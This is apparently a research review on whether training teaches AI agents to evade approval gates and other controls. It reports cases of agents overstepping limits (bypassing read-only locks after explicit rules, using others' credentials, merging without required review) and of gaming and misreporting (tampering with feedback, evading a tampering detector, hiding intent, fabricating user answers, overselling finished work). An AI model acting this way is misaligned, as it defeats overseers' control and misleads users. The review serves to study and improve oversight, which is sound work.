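The delay from waiting for approval affects training only if it lowers the agent's reward. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent receives a reward only at the end, for completing the task. With that kind of reward, waiting makes no difference unless the agent runs out of time or steps. If the reviewer approved 97% of requests and approved requests always led to success, the ungated route would have to succeed more than 97% of the time to earn a higher average reward.

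Other systems discount later rewards, as in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026). With a discount factor of 0.99, one extra step would reduce a final reward of 10 by 0.1, and ten extra steps by about 1. However, asking for approval may not add a step. If the program pauses until someone answers, the agent earns the same reward whether approval takes a second or five hours.

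A refusal will usually lower the reward if the scoring system only checks whether the agent finished the task. It may not if the system also gives credit for stopping when told to or for finding a safer alternative. Developers can also penalize the ungated route. In the example with 60% approval, that route is worth 3.2 more than asking. If checks caught the agent one time in ten, a penalty of more than 32 would make asking the better choice.

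An agent may not learn to avoid a gate even when avoiding it would earn more reward on average. With 97% approval and a penalty of 1 for asking, an approved request earns 9, the same as the ungated route, so the rewards differ only when the reviewer refuses. Some training algorithms compare a small group of attempts at the same task. If the agent asks for approval in four attempts in a group, there is an 89% chance that the reviewer approves all four, and the rewards then give the algorithm no basis for favouring either route. At 60% approval, the chance is only 13%. Agents should therefore learn avoidance much faster from a reviewer who often refuses.

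The model also has to try the ungated route before training can reward it. A capable model may do so immediately, and may even settle on a shortcut before trying anything safer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports this behavior in experiments where a supervisor was sometimes absent.

### Training without a gate

All of this assumes that the agent encounters a gate during training, which may not happen. The training loop in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* sends each command straight to the environment, with no approval step. An agent trained this way can't learn that a gate reduces its reward, because nobody makes it wait or refuses a request. In the example, it would compare 10 with 9 and learn to use the route that later turns out to need approval. If the ungated route had earned more reward, it would have learned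 to use that one, for reasons unrelated to the gate.

Training without gates could still affect how an agent responds to a refusal. Software tasks contain other obstacles, such as missing files and failed logins, and agents earn reward for getting past them. A refusal reaches the model as text, much like an error message, so the model might try to get past it too. This is a guess about how training carries over to new situations, and none of the theorems here can confirm it or rule it out.

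A language model may also work out how a gate affects its task without learning this from rewards. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training environments, describes agents that choose each action based on everything they have seen so far, which can include the approval rules and earlier refusals. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which re-examines Langlois and Everitt's model, notes that an agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about how others can override its decisions. So even if developers found a training method that ignored interventions, as Q-learning does, a model that could read the rules might still take them into account.

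Gates could also enter training later, if a company trained its next model on records of real sessions, which would include requests that users had refused. The effect would depend on how the company scored those sessions, especially on whether an agent that stopped after a refusal could score as well as one that finished the task another way.

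## Training experiments on whether optimization produces avoidance

A direct test for learned avoidance would compare two copies of a model whose training differs only in whether the approval gate reduces their reward. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, although several come close to parts of it.

Researchers would have to record more than the number of approval requests. A model that makes fewer requests may be finishing its tasks through routes that don't need approval, but it may also have learned to ask only when necessary, or to give up on work that needs approval. In the experiment closest to the question, the model partly gave up on such work.

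### Training on a gate's refusals

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used the decisions of an automated gate to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. (This is not the Yu who studied pull requests.) The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel and office work while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The gate was a fixed program that checked each action against a written policy. For example, it refused a payment if the user hadn't named the recipient and the recipient wasn't in the account's records.

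The model first attempted the training tasks with the gate off. Yu then ran the records through the gate and paired up attempts at the same task. In each pair, one attempt had succeeded without a forbidden action, and Yu had cut off the other right after its first forbidden action. Training on 113 such pairs made the model more likely to produce the compliant attempts and less likely to produce the forbidden actions. The table shows its behaviour on new tasks under attack.

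| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden action | 37.2% | 10.3% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| Runs in which the gate intervened, when on | 39.2% | 8.8% |
| Permitted payments per 100 banking runs | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Permitted calendar entries per 100 travel runs | 16.7 | 0 |

The gate's decisions caused much of the improvement. When Yu trained the model on failed attempts that contained no forbidden action, 31.9% of runs still contained one. But the model also stopped using gated tools when the gate would have allowed it. The two new travel tasks that required a change both needed a calendar entry, and the success rate on them fell from 64.3% to zero. The fall in payments is harder to interpret. The gate permitted payments to anyone already in the account's records, including payments an attacker had asked for, and the success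 rate on banking tasks stayed at 40%. The user may therefore not have wanted some of the missing payments.

Part of the cause was that the model had too few good examples to learn from. None of the compliant attempts in the training records included a payment, because the gate had wrongly refused the only successful ones. The model could learn that payments led to rejection, but not which payments were acceptable. This can't be the whole explanation, since the records included 25 legitimate calendar entries.

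On a second benchmark, about airline bookings, similar training made the model stop changing bookings, with no changes in 60 simulated conversations. It still passed 31.7% of the tests, presumably because some customers' requests required no change. An agent like this never triggers the gate, so a company that looked only at the number of refusals would think the training had worked perfectly.

None of this shows that the model moved to ungated routes. Its use of two ungated tools, for creating and appending to files, fell slightly. But neither tool can send money or fill in a calendar, so the model had nothing to gain by switching to them. It also never encountered a live refusal in training, so it had no chance to discover that another route worked after the gate blocked the first.

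### Agents that could tamper with their feedback

In older experiments, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world where they could also cheat. The world contained pairs of blocks whose distance apart stored the feedback the agent learned from, so an agent could raise its own score by moving the blocks.

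Some of the agents learned from approval instead of ordinary reward. At each step, an approver rated how good an action was, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent was trained to maximize the rating for that step alone. The approver was a neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand on the same task, with rewards that the agent couldn't alter. It did not check for tampering. Its ratings were a training signal and never blocked an action, so "approval" here does not mean permission to act.

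An agent that learns from approval can still profit from tampering, because moving the blocks raises the rating that it receives for moving the blocks. Decoupled approval breaks this link. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the approver about the other, and the feedback changes only how likely the action it asked about becomes:

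**observed feedback = approval of the action asked about + distortion from the action taken**

Suppose tampering adds 100 to whatever rating comes back. If the agent tampers while asking about picking an apple, the extra 100 goes to picking apples. If it picks an apple while asking about tampering, tampering gets no bonus. Over many steps the bonuses cancel out, and Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without distortion. The proof assumes that the distortion is equally large whichever action the agent asks about, so it wouldn't cover an action that raises the ratings only for questions about itself.

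| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came with the switch from ordinary reward to approval. An agent that optimizes only for the current step gains nothing by seeking out blocks, though it will still tamper with any it encounters on the way to an apple. This comparison is partly confounded, because the approver also gave the agent far more information about how to do the task. Comparing plain with decoupled approval avoids this problem, since only the decoupling changed. With policy gradients, the method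 closest to how developers train language models, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

The tampering detector result is the most relevant to approval gates. The detector was a second network that lowered the agent's reward when it flagged possible tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was fairly high. It had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to tamper in a way the detector missed, and did so in 46% of episodes. The detector still checked everything the agent did, so the catch rate fell because the agent adapted, not because of reduced coverage or reviewer fatigue. A company that trains an agent against its own automated reviewer runs the same risk.

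A 2017 human-intervention study found that an agent could learn to defeat a filter trained on a person's decisions. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalizing a model for stating bad intent in its reasoning can lead it to hide the intent while continuing the behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) found that training only on monitored tasks can widen the gap between a model's monitored and unmonitored compliance, at least in a model first given certain traits.

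Uesato and colleagues also describe a design much closer to an approval gate. The agent describes each action to a person, who rates it before the agent carries it out, so an act of tampering can't affect its own rating. They consider this impractical and use it only to explain their method. The design also depends on the person seeing every action, whereas an ordinary approval gate covers only some.

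### Making a rule not apply

If only some actions need approval, an agent may be able to change whether its action is one of them. In the University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance. The agent follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately creating the conditions for an exception.

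In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late. If it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, it earns more reward and creates the delay that allows it to speed. In another, an agent playing Pac-Man may eat ghosts only in self-defence, when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts. Approval gates often have exceptions too. If purchases below a certain amount need no approval, an agent could split a large purchase into several small ones.

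In Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm when an exception has suspended the rule and the agent then does what the rule would otherwise forbid, unless one of two excuses applies. The first is that something else caused the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent caused the exception while properly pursuing another goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise, such as serving a crowded tram stop. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely.

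Under the proposed remedy, the agent learns a separate estimate of each of these and applies them in a strict order. It first keeps only the options with the fewest expected violations, and among those, the ones that rely least on exceptions it created itself. It then prefers options that reach more of its goals, followed by those that rely less on exceptions of any kind. It considers reward last, so no amount of reward can make up for a violation.

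Alcaraz tested three versions of the remedy on six small invented cases. The versions behaved correctly in four, five and six cases, while a policy that only maximized reward did so in one. This is limited evidence that optimization produces avoidance, because in three of its five failures the reward-maximizing policy broke the rule outright, having considered only reward. It created an exception for itself only in the tram case. A better comparison would have been an agent that avoids outright violations and otherwise maximizes reward, since that agent has the most to gain from exceptions.

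The remedy would also be hard to apply to a coding agent. Designers would have to specify the agent's goals and recognize every situation where an exception applies, which is easy on a tram line with a few states but much harder when the agent can write any command.

### Training an agent to ask

An agent penalized for asking won't necessarily learn to avoid it, because training can penalize harm more heavily. Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios to test this. In each, an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important, such as how long a guest should have access. One language model played the agent and another played the human overseer. Every question and every check reduced the reward slightly, and harm reduced it much more.

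After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones, averaged over ten runs. Training also rewarded stopping. In the smart-lock scenario, halting because of a risk earned 6 points, compared with 30 for full success.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn to ask selectively even when asking lowers its reward. But the designers had decided in advance which steps were risky, and the model had no route to the same result that avoided both approval and the risk of the penalty. The overseer checked 99.8% of risky steps, which made it far more reliable than the people in Anthropic's experiment.

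In a simpler version, an agent crossed a grid with patches of lava. During training, the share of steps at which it asked fell from about 50% to 28%, while safety violations fell from about 15% to zero. A decline in requests can therefore be a sign that training is working.

How much an agent should ask depends heavily on how the reward compares a needless question with a missed one. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people, gives 1 point for rightly acting without asking, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for failing to ask when it should have. If q is the chance that a question is necessary, asking earns q − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2q. Asking is then the better choice when:

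**q > (1 + c) / 3**

With c at 0.2, the robot should ask only if there is at least a 40% chance that it needs to. That may be reasonable for a robot that isn't sure which cup to fetch, but not for an agent about to delete a database. If the penalty for a missed question were 50 points instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 2%.

Other projects reward good questions directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses 25,000 conversations, some deliberately ambiguous, and rewards a model for both when and what it asks. *AgentAsk* (2025), which covers agents that question each other, rewards a question that resolves the issue and penalizes one that needs a follow-up. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores how informative each question is, and notes that the agent can't learn from this score in attempts where it never asks. An agent that already avoids asking may therefore need examples of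 good questions before rewards can have much effect.

These papers study clarifying questions, which differ from requests for permission. The answer to a clarifying question helps the agent finish its task, so asking can be worthwhile. The best answer to a permission request only lets the agent do what it already planned to do. An agent that has learned to ask which folder the user means might still not ask whether it may delete the folder.

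None of these experiments measured whether training can teach an agent to stop after a refusal and report it. The reward for stopping might have to be large. In the earlier example with 60% approval, a finished task earns 10 points, the ungated route earns 9 and each request loses 0.2. Asking is then better only if stopping after a refusal earns more than 8 points, before the 0.2 is deducted. But with a reward that large, the agent has little reason to look for a safer way to finish, and it might even learn to request things it expects the reviewer to refuse. The reward could be smaller if training also penalized the ungated route.

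### Moonshot's explanation of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, attributes this kind of behaviour in its open model K3 to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. When K3 meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request, it may make decisions that the user didn't expect. The company advises users who need firm boundaries to spell them out in the model's instructions.

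The explanation is plausible. If nobody answers questions during a long training task, an agent that stops at every unclear point will finish fewer tasks than one that guesses and carries on. Moonshot AI also knows far more than outsiders about how it trained K3. But the announcement doesn't describe any experiment that tested the explanation, and Lim and Neo (2026) call it speculation in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*.

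Lim and Neo compared K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only K3 kept bypassing file protections after an explicit rule against it, which it did in 13 of 100 tests. They think this supports Moonshot's report of excessive proactiveness. The result supports the claim that K3 oversteps its instructions, but it can't show that training on long tasks is the reason. The three models come from different companies, which probably used different data, training tasks, scoring and safety training, and the other two companies may well have trained on long tasks too. With only three models, almost any other difference between K3 and the other two would explain the result equally well.

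The test may also have affected K3 more than the other models. Each conversation began with part of a real Claude session, which the tested model had to continue. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output can become highly unstable when it takes over a session from another model. Lim and Neo acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it continues work that isn't its own, but they didn't measure this effect.

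To isolate the cause, researchers could train four copies of one starting model for the same amount of time. Two copies would get short tasks and two would get long ones, and only one copy in each pair would earn credit for stopping to ask. If long tasks led to more overstepping only when asking earned no credit, the scoring would be a likelier cause than the length of the tasks, and developers could correct it without giving up long tasks. The experiment wouldn't need a model as large as K3. Giving only some copies training tasks with an approval gate that made it harder to score well would test directly for learned avoidance.

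## Tests of what agents do when an action is blocked

Most of the training experiments used small models or simulated worlds. Researchers have also tested how the agents people use today respond to obstacles in ordinary tasks, such as a locked file, a refused request or a restricted machine.

### A read-only file in a real coding session

Capable models increasingly recognize artificial tests and change their behaviour, so Lim and Neo built their tests from real work. Their method, Continuation Audits, starts with 100 recorded Claude Code sessions from a public dataset. A language model picks a natural point to cut each session. The model under test then takes over as the agent, while another model, the auditor, writes the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. A judge model scores only what the agent did after the cut.

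In the locked-file scenario, the user discusses a new feature that requires changing a particular file, then asks the agent to build it. When the agent tries to edit the file, it receives an error saying the file is read-only. The judge counts any step meant to unlock the file or to write the protected content some other way, even if the step fails.

When the instructions had no rule about read-only files, each of the three models took such a step in 87 to 94 of its 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions that told the agent not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. With samples of this size, the true rate could be as high as 4% for the two models that stopped, and from 8% to 21% for K3.

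In an earlier test that inspired this scenario, three agents bypassed locks on source files in 89% to 100% of runs and locks on test files in 40% to 94%.

The models were much more cautious about using someone else's identity. In another scenario, a code-hosting service rejected the agent's credentials, and a colleague's valid credentials were in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credentials in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. This probably understates the risk, because in some sessions the agent never came across them.

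### Did the agents take the lock for a fault?

Files can become read-only by accident, and the user had just asked the agent to change this one. An agent could reasonably conclude that the lock was a mistake and that the user would want it removed. The models' comments fit this reading, as most of them tended to describe the error as something to fix or clear.

Lim and Neo added the explicit rule to test whether the models had taken the lock for a fault. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro are what one would expect if they had. K3's 13 cases are harder to explain that way, because the rule made clear that the lock was deliberate. In one, K3 called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it had to work around it. In another, K3 tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit.

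One GPT-5.6 Terra session without the rule also fits poorly. After its first attempt failed, the model found a second protection, which Lim and Neo consider clearly deliberate. It removed that one too and described the step as routine. It then continued for another sixty messages without asking the user about the lock or restoring it.

The rule made clear that the lock was intentional and also prohibited a workaround. Testing a version that only explained the lock would show how much of the improvement came from correcting a misunderstanding.

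The audits have other limits. The locked files weren't real, and the auditor made up the result of every command, so an attempt that would fail on a real computer might have succeeded in the test. Each model also had only one try per session. The auditor and the judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is related to one of the three models under test, and this could bias the comparison between the three. But the judge seems reliable on the main question. A person rechecked ten locked-file cases and agreed with the judge on all eight that they could decide.

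The method seems to make tests more realistic. When a judge model had to choose between an audit and an unrelated real session, it took the audit for the real one 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for tests written from scratch. Models showed suspicion of a test in only five of the 900 audits, although three of those five involved the locked file. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

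### The wording of refusals

If agents treat an unexplained refusal like a fault, a clearer message should help. Joshi recommends that the message name whoever refused and state that the action did not take place. An agent can also mistake a shutdown for a refusal, because a program that shuts down while a request is waiting may record "cancel" even though nobody answered. Joshi checked that refusals in one program contained the recommended information, but did not measure whether that information changed what models did next.

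*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes an automated rule checker for agents and tests how they respond when it blocks an action. Agents often repeated the same request after a denial with no explanation. When denials included an explanation of what was missing, the number of blocked requests from five models fell from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered in a permitted way, for example by getting the user's confirmation and asking again, after 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. The share of tasks finished rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

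If the same reduction held for permission prompts, it would also help human reviewers. A reviewer who kept refusing an agent's repeated requests would have about a quarter fewer to answer, and so less reason to stop reading them.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found a similar pattern with a search tool that refused when it had no supporting passages. The agents were supposed to decline to answer when this happened. Refusals that included instructions worked best, followed by refusals that explained the problem. Agents declined about as often after a bare refusal (79.5%) as after an empty list of results (79.4%). The model Search-R1 almost never declined. It searched more instead, and in 72% of the resulting wrong answers its reasoning mentioned a finding it had not been given. Ignoring a search tool's refusal is much less serious than overriding a person's decision, so this is only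 indirect evidence about approval gates.

Advice on how to recover from a denial can make an agent more likely to work around it. *From Denial to Detour* (2026), a study of how agents respond to denied actions, found that GPT-4o mini tried another way to the forbidden result in ten of ten runs with a recovery hint and none of ten without it. Refusing with only "try something else" could have the same effect. The instructions that accompany refusals from OpenAI's automated reviewer allow only a materially safer alternative, which in principle avoids this problem.

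### Stating what the task covers

An agent can also overstep when nothing blocks it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine jobs where they could do more than they were asked. One job was to tidy a folder that contained some obvious rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. The paper's benchmark, Overeager-Bench, has 500 scenarios, and the tests covered about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. A fixed program, not another language model, decided whether the agent had overstepped.

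An experiment before the main benchmark tested 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The two versions were otherwise identical.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Removing the statement of limits raised the rate of overstepping by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. The effect was far smaller in the full benchmark, which also varied the wording of the request, the files in the folder and other details. Two models overstepped 2.6 and 3.1 points less often with explicit limits than without any, differences small enough to be chance. The first test's results were also unstable. When Qu and colleagues generated another version, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of scenarios without the statement,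 compared with 21.1% in the original. Clear limits probably help, but most users should expect an effect smaller than 17 points.

### Why OpenHands overstepped less

The choice of product made a larger and more consistent difference in the full benchmark. Three models ran in all four products:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
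| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Qu and colleagues switched off approval prompts in all four products they tested, so their results are not evidence that approval gates work. OpenHands had lower rates than the other three products (0.2–4.5%, against 5.4–27.7%). Qu and colleagues credit this to OpenHands asking before it continues, but in one published example it deleted files marked "do not delete" without asking anyone.

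OpenHands completed the most tasks, so doing less work doesn't explain why it overstepped less. Excluded runs don't explain it either. The researchers left out runs that exceeded the time limit, which was ten minutes per task for OpenHands and five for the others. Only 12 OpenHands runs with GLM-4.6 and 15 with MiniMax-M2.7 exceeded it. Even if the agent had overstepped in all of them, its rates would be 6.8% and 3.2%, still the lowest for those models.

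Scoring errors explain a little of the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands. Human reviewers agreed with 19 of the program's 25 flags in a sample of runs, and all six disagreements came from one type of scenario with a faulty check. In one repeat of the benchmark, the program flagged 73% of Claude Code's runs of this type and none of OpenHands's. Without this type, Claude Code's overall rate in that repeat would fall from 12.4% to about 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for OpenHands.

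The remaining possible explanations include the products' built-in instructions and the tools they give the model. OpenHands may tell the model to be more careful. Whatever the cause, the effect didn't hold in clean-up tasks, where OpenHands overstepped in 20% of runs and Claude Code in 8%. To measure the effect of an approval gate, researchers would have to run the same product and model with approval prompts on and off, and have someone answer the prompts.

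### What restrictions cost an agent

Restrictions can make a job harder even for an agent that respects them. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which runs coding tasks on a computer with enforced security rules. The strictest setting limited network access to approved sites, made most of the system read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents weren't told about the rules and found out only when something failed.

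All twelve combinations of model and product did worse under the strictest setting. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%.

The rules made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. The other 82 still had a permitted solution. For 50 of these, the benchmark's standard solution still worked, and the agents' success rate hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, so agents often missed a permitted route.

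The agents rarely gave up early, though. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that failed early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. The researchers also read 200 runs by one agent on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra spending went on building substitutes for things the agent could no longer get in the usual way.

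A company would want this persistence from an agent that can't reach its usual download site but can get the same software from an approved one. In the locked-file test, similar persistence counts as overstepping. The difference is the restriction's purpose. A limit on download sites is meant to control where software comes from, so using an approved source respects it. A lock on a file may be meant to prevent a particular change, and making the same change elsewhere defeats that purpose. An agent that sees only "permission denied" has to guess which kind of restriction it has met.

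An agent that keeps trying after being blocked can also tire a reviewer. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 denied operations each. Some of these may have been automatic retries by other software, but if each had produced a permission prompt, the user would have faced about ten prompts per run.

A restriction that lowers an agent's success would usually also lower its reward during training. Boundary-Bench tested only models that had already finished training, so it shows how large this penalty might be, but not how a model would respond to it.

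### A forbidden route that would have worked

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) tested agents on tasks that needed a service that refused their requests. The project's documentation described an older route that would have worked, but marked it "do not use". Claude Code, Codex CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each tried five such projects under three conditions.

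Dhuri switched off the products' permission prompts. In two of the conditions, a separate filter blocked any request to the forbidden route. Unlike an approval gate, the filter involved no human decision.

| Instructions in the project | Filter | Stopped and reported the refusal | Tried the forbidden route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Rules file | On | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
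| Neutral file with no rules | Off | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

With the filter on, every run ended with the agent reporting the refusal, including the one in which the agent first tried the forbidden route. With the filter off, one agent sent a request by that route and called it a check. These results look far better than those for the locked file without a rule. The warning in the documentation probably helped, because even the agents without a rules file could see that the alternative was off limits. But the models, products and tasks also differed, and 15 successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%.

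The test was supposed to show whether a rules file changes behaviour when no filter is present. An error in the script that ran the test left the filter on for both the agents with the rules file and those without one, so that comparison is missing.

In a related scenario, the agent's own access token had expired, and a file that the task didn't require contained a more powerful one. OpenCode used that token in all five runs without a rules file and in four of five with the neutral file. When the rules said never to use a credential that it hadn't been given for the task, it tried to use such a credential in one of five runs, and the filter stopped it. Claude Code and Codex CLI never used the token in any condition. Five runs per condition are too few to establish that the rule had an effect, but the difference is in the same direction as in the locked-file result.

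On ordinary programming tasks, the rules file reduced Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. The agent had applied one of the rules to parts of the work where the task didn't call for it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

### How a permission prompt differs from a lock

Unlike a file lock, a permission prompt goes to someone who can approve the action, so the agent has a reason to ask. A refused prompt also shows that someone objected to the action, whereas a read-only error may be an accident. If the findings on wording carry over, agents should work around a refused prompt less often than a lock. None of these tests measured the difference, because none had a person or an automated reviewer answering an agent's permission prompts.

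Claude Code ends the agent's turn when the user refuses an action without commenting. A test of whether agents look for another way to do a blocked action would therefore need to cover cases where the agent continues, such as a refusal with a comment or a block in auto mode.

In these tests, agents improvised when something stopped them, but did so less when the rules were clear. Learned avoidance would have to appear before any refusal. *From Denial to Detour* has the closest result to that. It tested a policy that was meant to keep a file out of a shared folder but covered only one of the tools that could put it there. GPT-5.4 nano used a tool outside the policy from the start in 15 of 20 runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 6 of 20. In the nine runs where either model received the denial, it left the file where it was. Someone who saw only a log of refusals would therefore think the models had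 always obeyed, although the file reached the folder in 21 of the 40 runs.

That is a serious gap in coverage, and *From Denial to Detour* recommends that a denial block the same result for the rest of the session, whichever tool the agent uses. But the two models may have chosen the other tool because it suited the task. Running the same task without the policy would show whether they prefer that tool anyway. If they chose it more often when the policy was in force, they would be avoiding the gate, but they could have worked out how to do so from the rules they had just read. None of these studies varied how the models were trained, so none could trace such a preference to training.

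## Unauthorized actions recorded in real agent use

Researchers set up the situations in which they test blocked agents, so the rates they measure, such as the 0% to 94% in Lim and Neo's locked-file scenario, don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Records of real sessions give a better indication, but the percentages published from them range from below 0.01% to 38%, mostly because each measures something different.

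### Skipped checks and false claims

In 2026 the research lab Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts of coding-agent sessions. Some came from its own internal use of agents, and the rest from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a growing public collection of sessions from open-source developers. Lim and Neo also used *SWE-chat* for their audits.

Transluce looked for two kinds of behaviour. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. In "overselling", it tells the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, even though an accurate report would have been easy to give. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written rules and marked cases as severe if they had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live system, or were flagrant, such as inventing a record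 of approval. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the strongest case it could against each severe finding and could overturn it.

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Milder cases are not part of either figure.

In one session, the project required an approving review before anyone could merge a change into the main branch, the shared version of the code. The user had said nothing about merging, but the agent told them "Merging now", merged its change without the review, and set off an automatic deployment.

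In another session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan. A fault returned an empty answer to all sixteen of its questions, which the user had not seen. The agent recorded specific choices as the user's own and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user asked where the answers had come from. A company that checked only whether a decision was on file would have missed the problem. In other sessions, agents reported that a review had passed before the review was finished.

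Monitor evasion includes skipping or loosening automated tests as well as avoiding an approval gate. An action still counts if the agent admits it or restores the check afterwards. Under these rules, a user authorizes a skipped review by agreeing to a clear proposal to skip it, but not by saying "just get it done." This standard is sensible but can't settle every case. For example, one agent repeatedly merged changes despite the project's protections, and the user just asked for more changes, perhaps because they welcomed the shortcut.

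One person's sessions supplied almost half of the severe evasion cases behind the 1.9% figure, possibly because that person had written unusually explicit review rules. Without those cases, the rate would be roughly 1%, so the 1.9% figure doesn't describe a typical developer. But many sessions had no check to evade, which lowers the rate. If only a quarter of sessions had a check, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%.

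### Breakdowns that developers objected to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They counted a breakdown only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. A language model proposed 29,896 breakdowns, and a second pass kept 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

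Among the episodes that developers objected to, the agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.3% and gone beyond the scope of the request in 10.2%. An episode could have more than one label. These are percentages of episodes, not sessions. The 10.2% is equivalent to about eight episodes per 100 sessions, and some sessions may have contained several.

Many of the constraints also had nothing to do with safety. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, which Tang and colleagues also count as a violation. The 38.3% could therefore include both asking for approval too often and not asking at all. Overreach is closer to an unauthorized action. The agent typically treated a question about the code as permission to change it, or turned a narrow request into a broad one.

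In most episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. The judge found damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of them. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalizing a release without confirmation. The count of 11 is uncertain, because the judge's severity rating matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases they checked.

Tang and colleagues warn that safety depended on developers watching, since 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution needed a correction from the developer. They may be right, but the figure is partly a result of their method, which would usually leave out episodes where the agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before the developer objected.

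The Transluce study, by contrast, can find skipped reviews that the developer never noticed, because a judge reads the transcript. The two studies are not independent evidence from separate groups of developers, because both use data from *SWE-chat*, which supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions.

### Controls that failed in both directions

Public bug reports contain more detail about what the user expected. For *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026), who also ran the simulated-day experiment on permission rules, gathered 1,161 GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Yan screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent or its controls departed from what the user expected. The 30 are well-documented cases that Yan chose for close study, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

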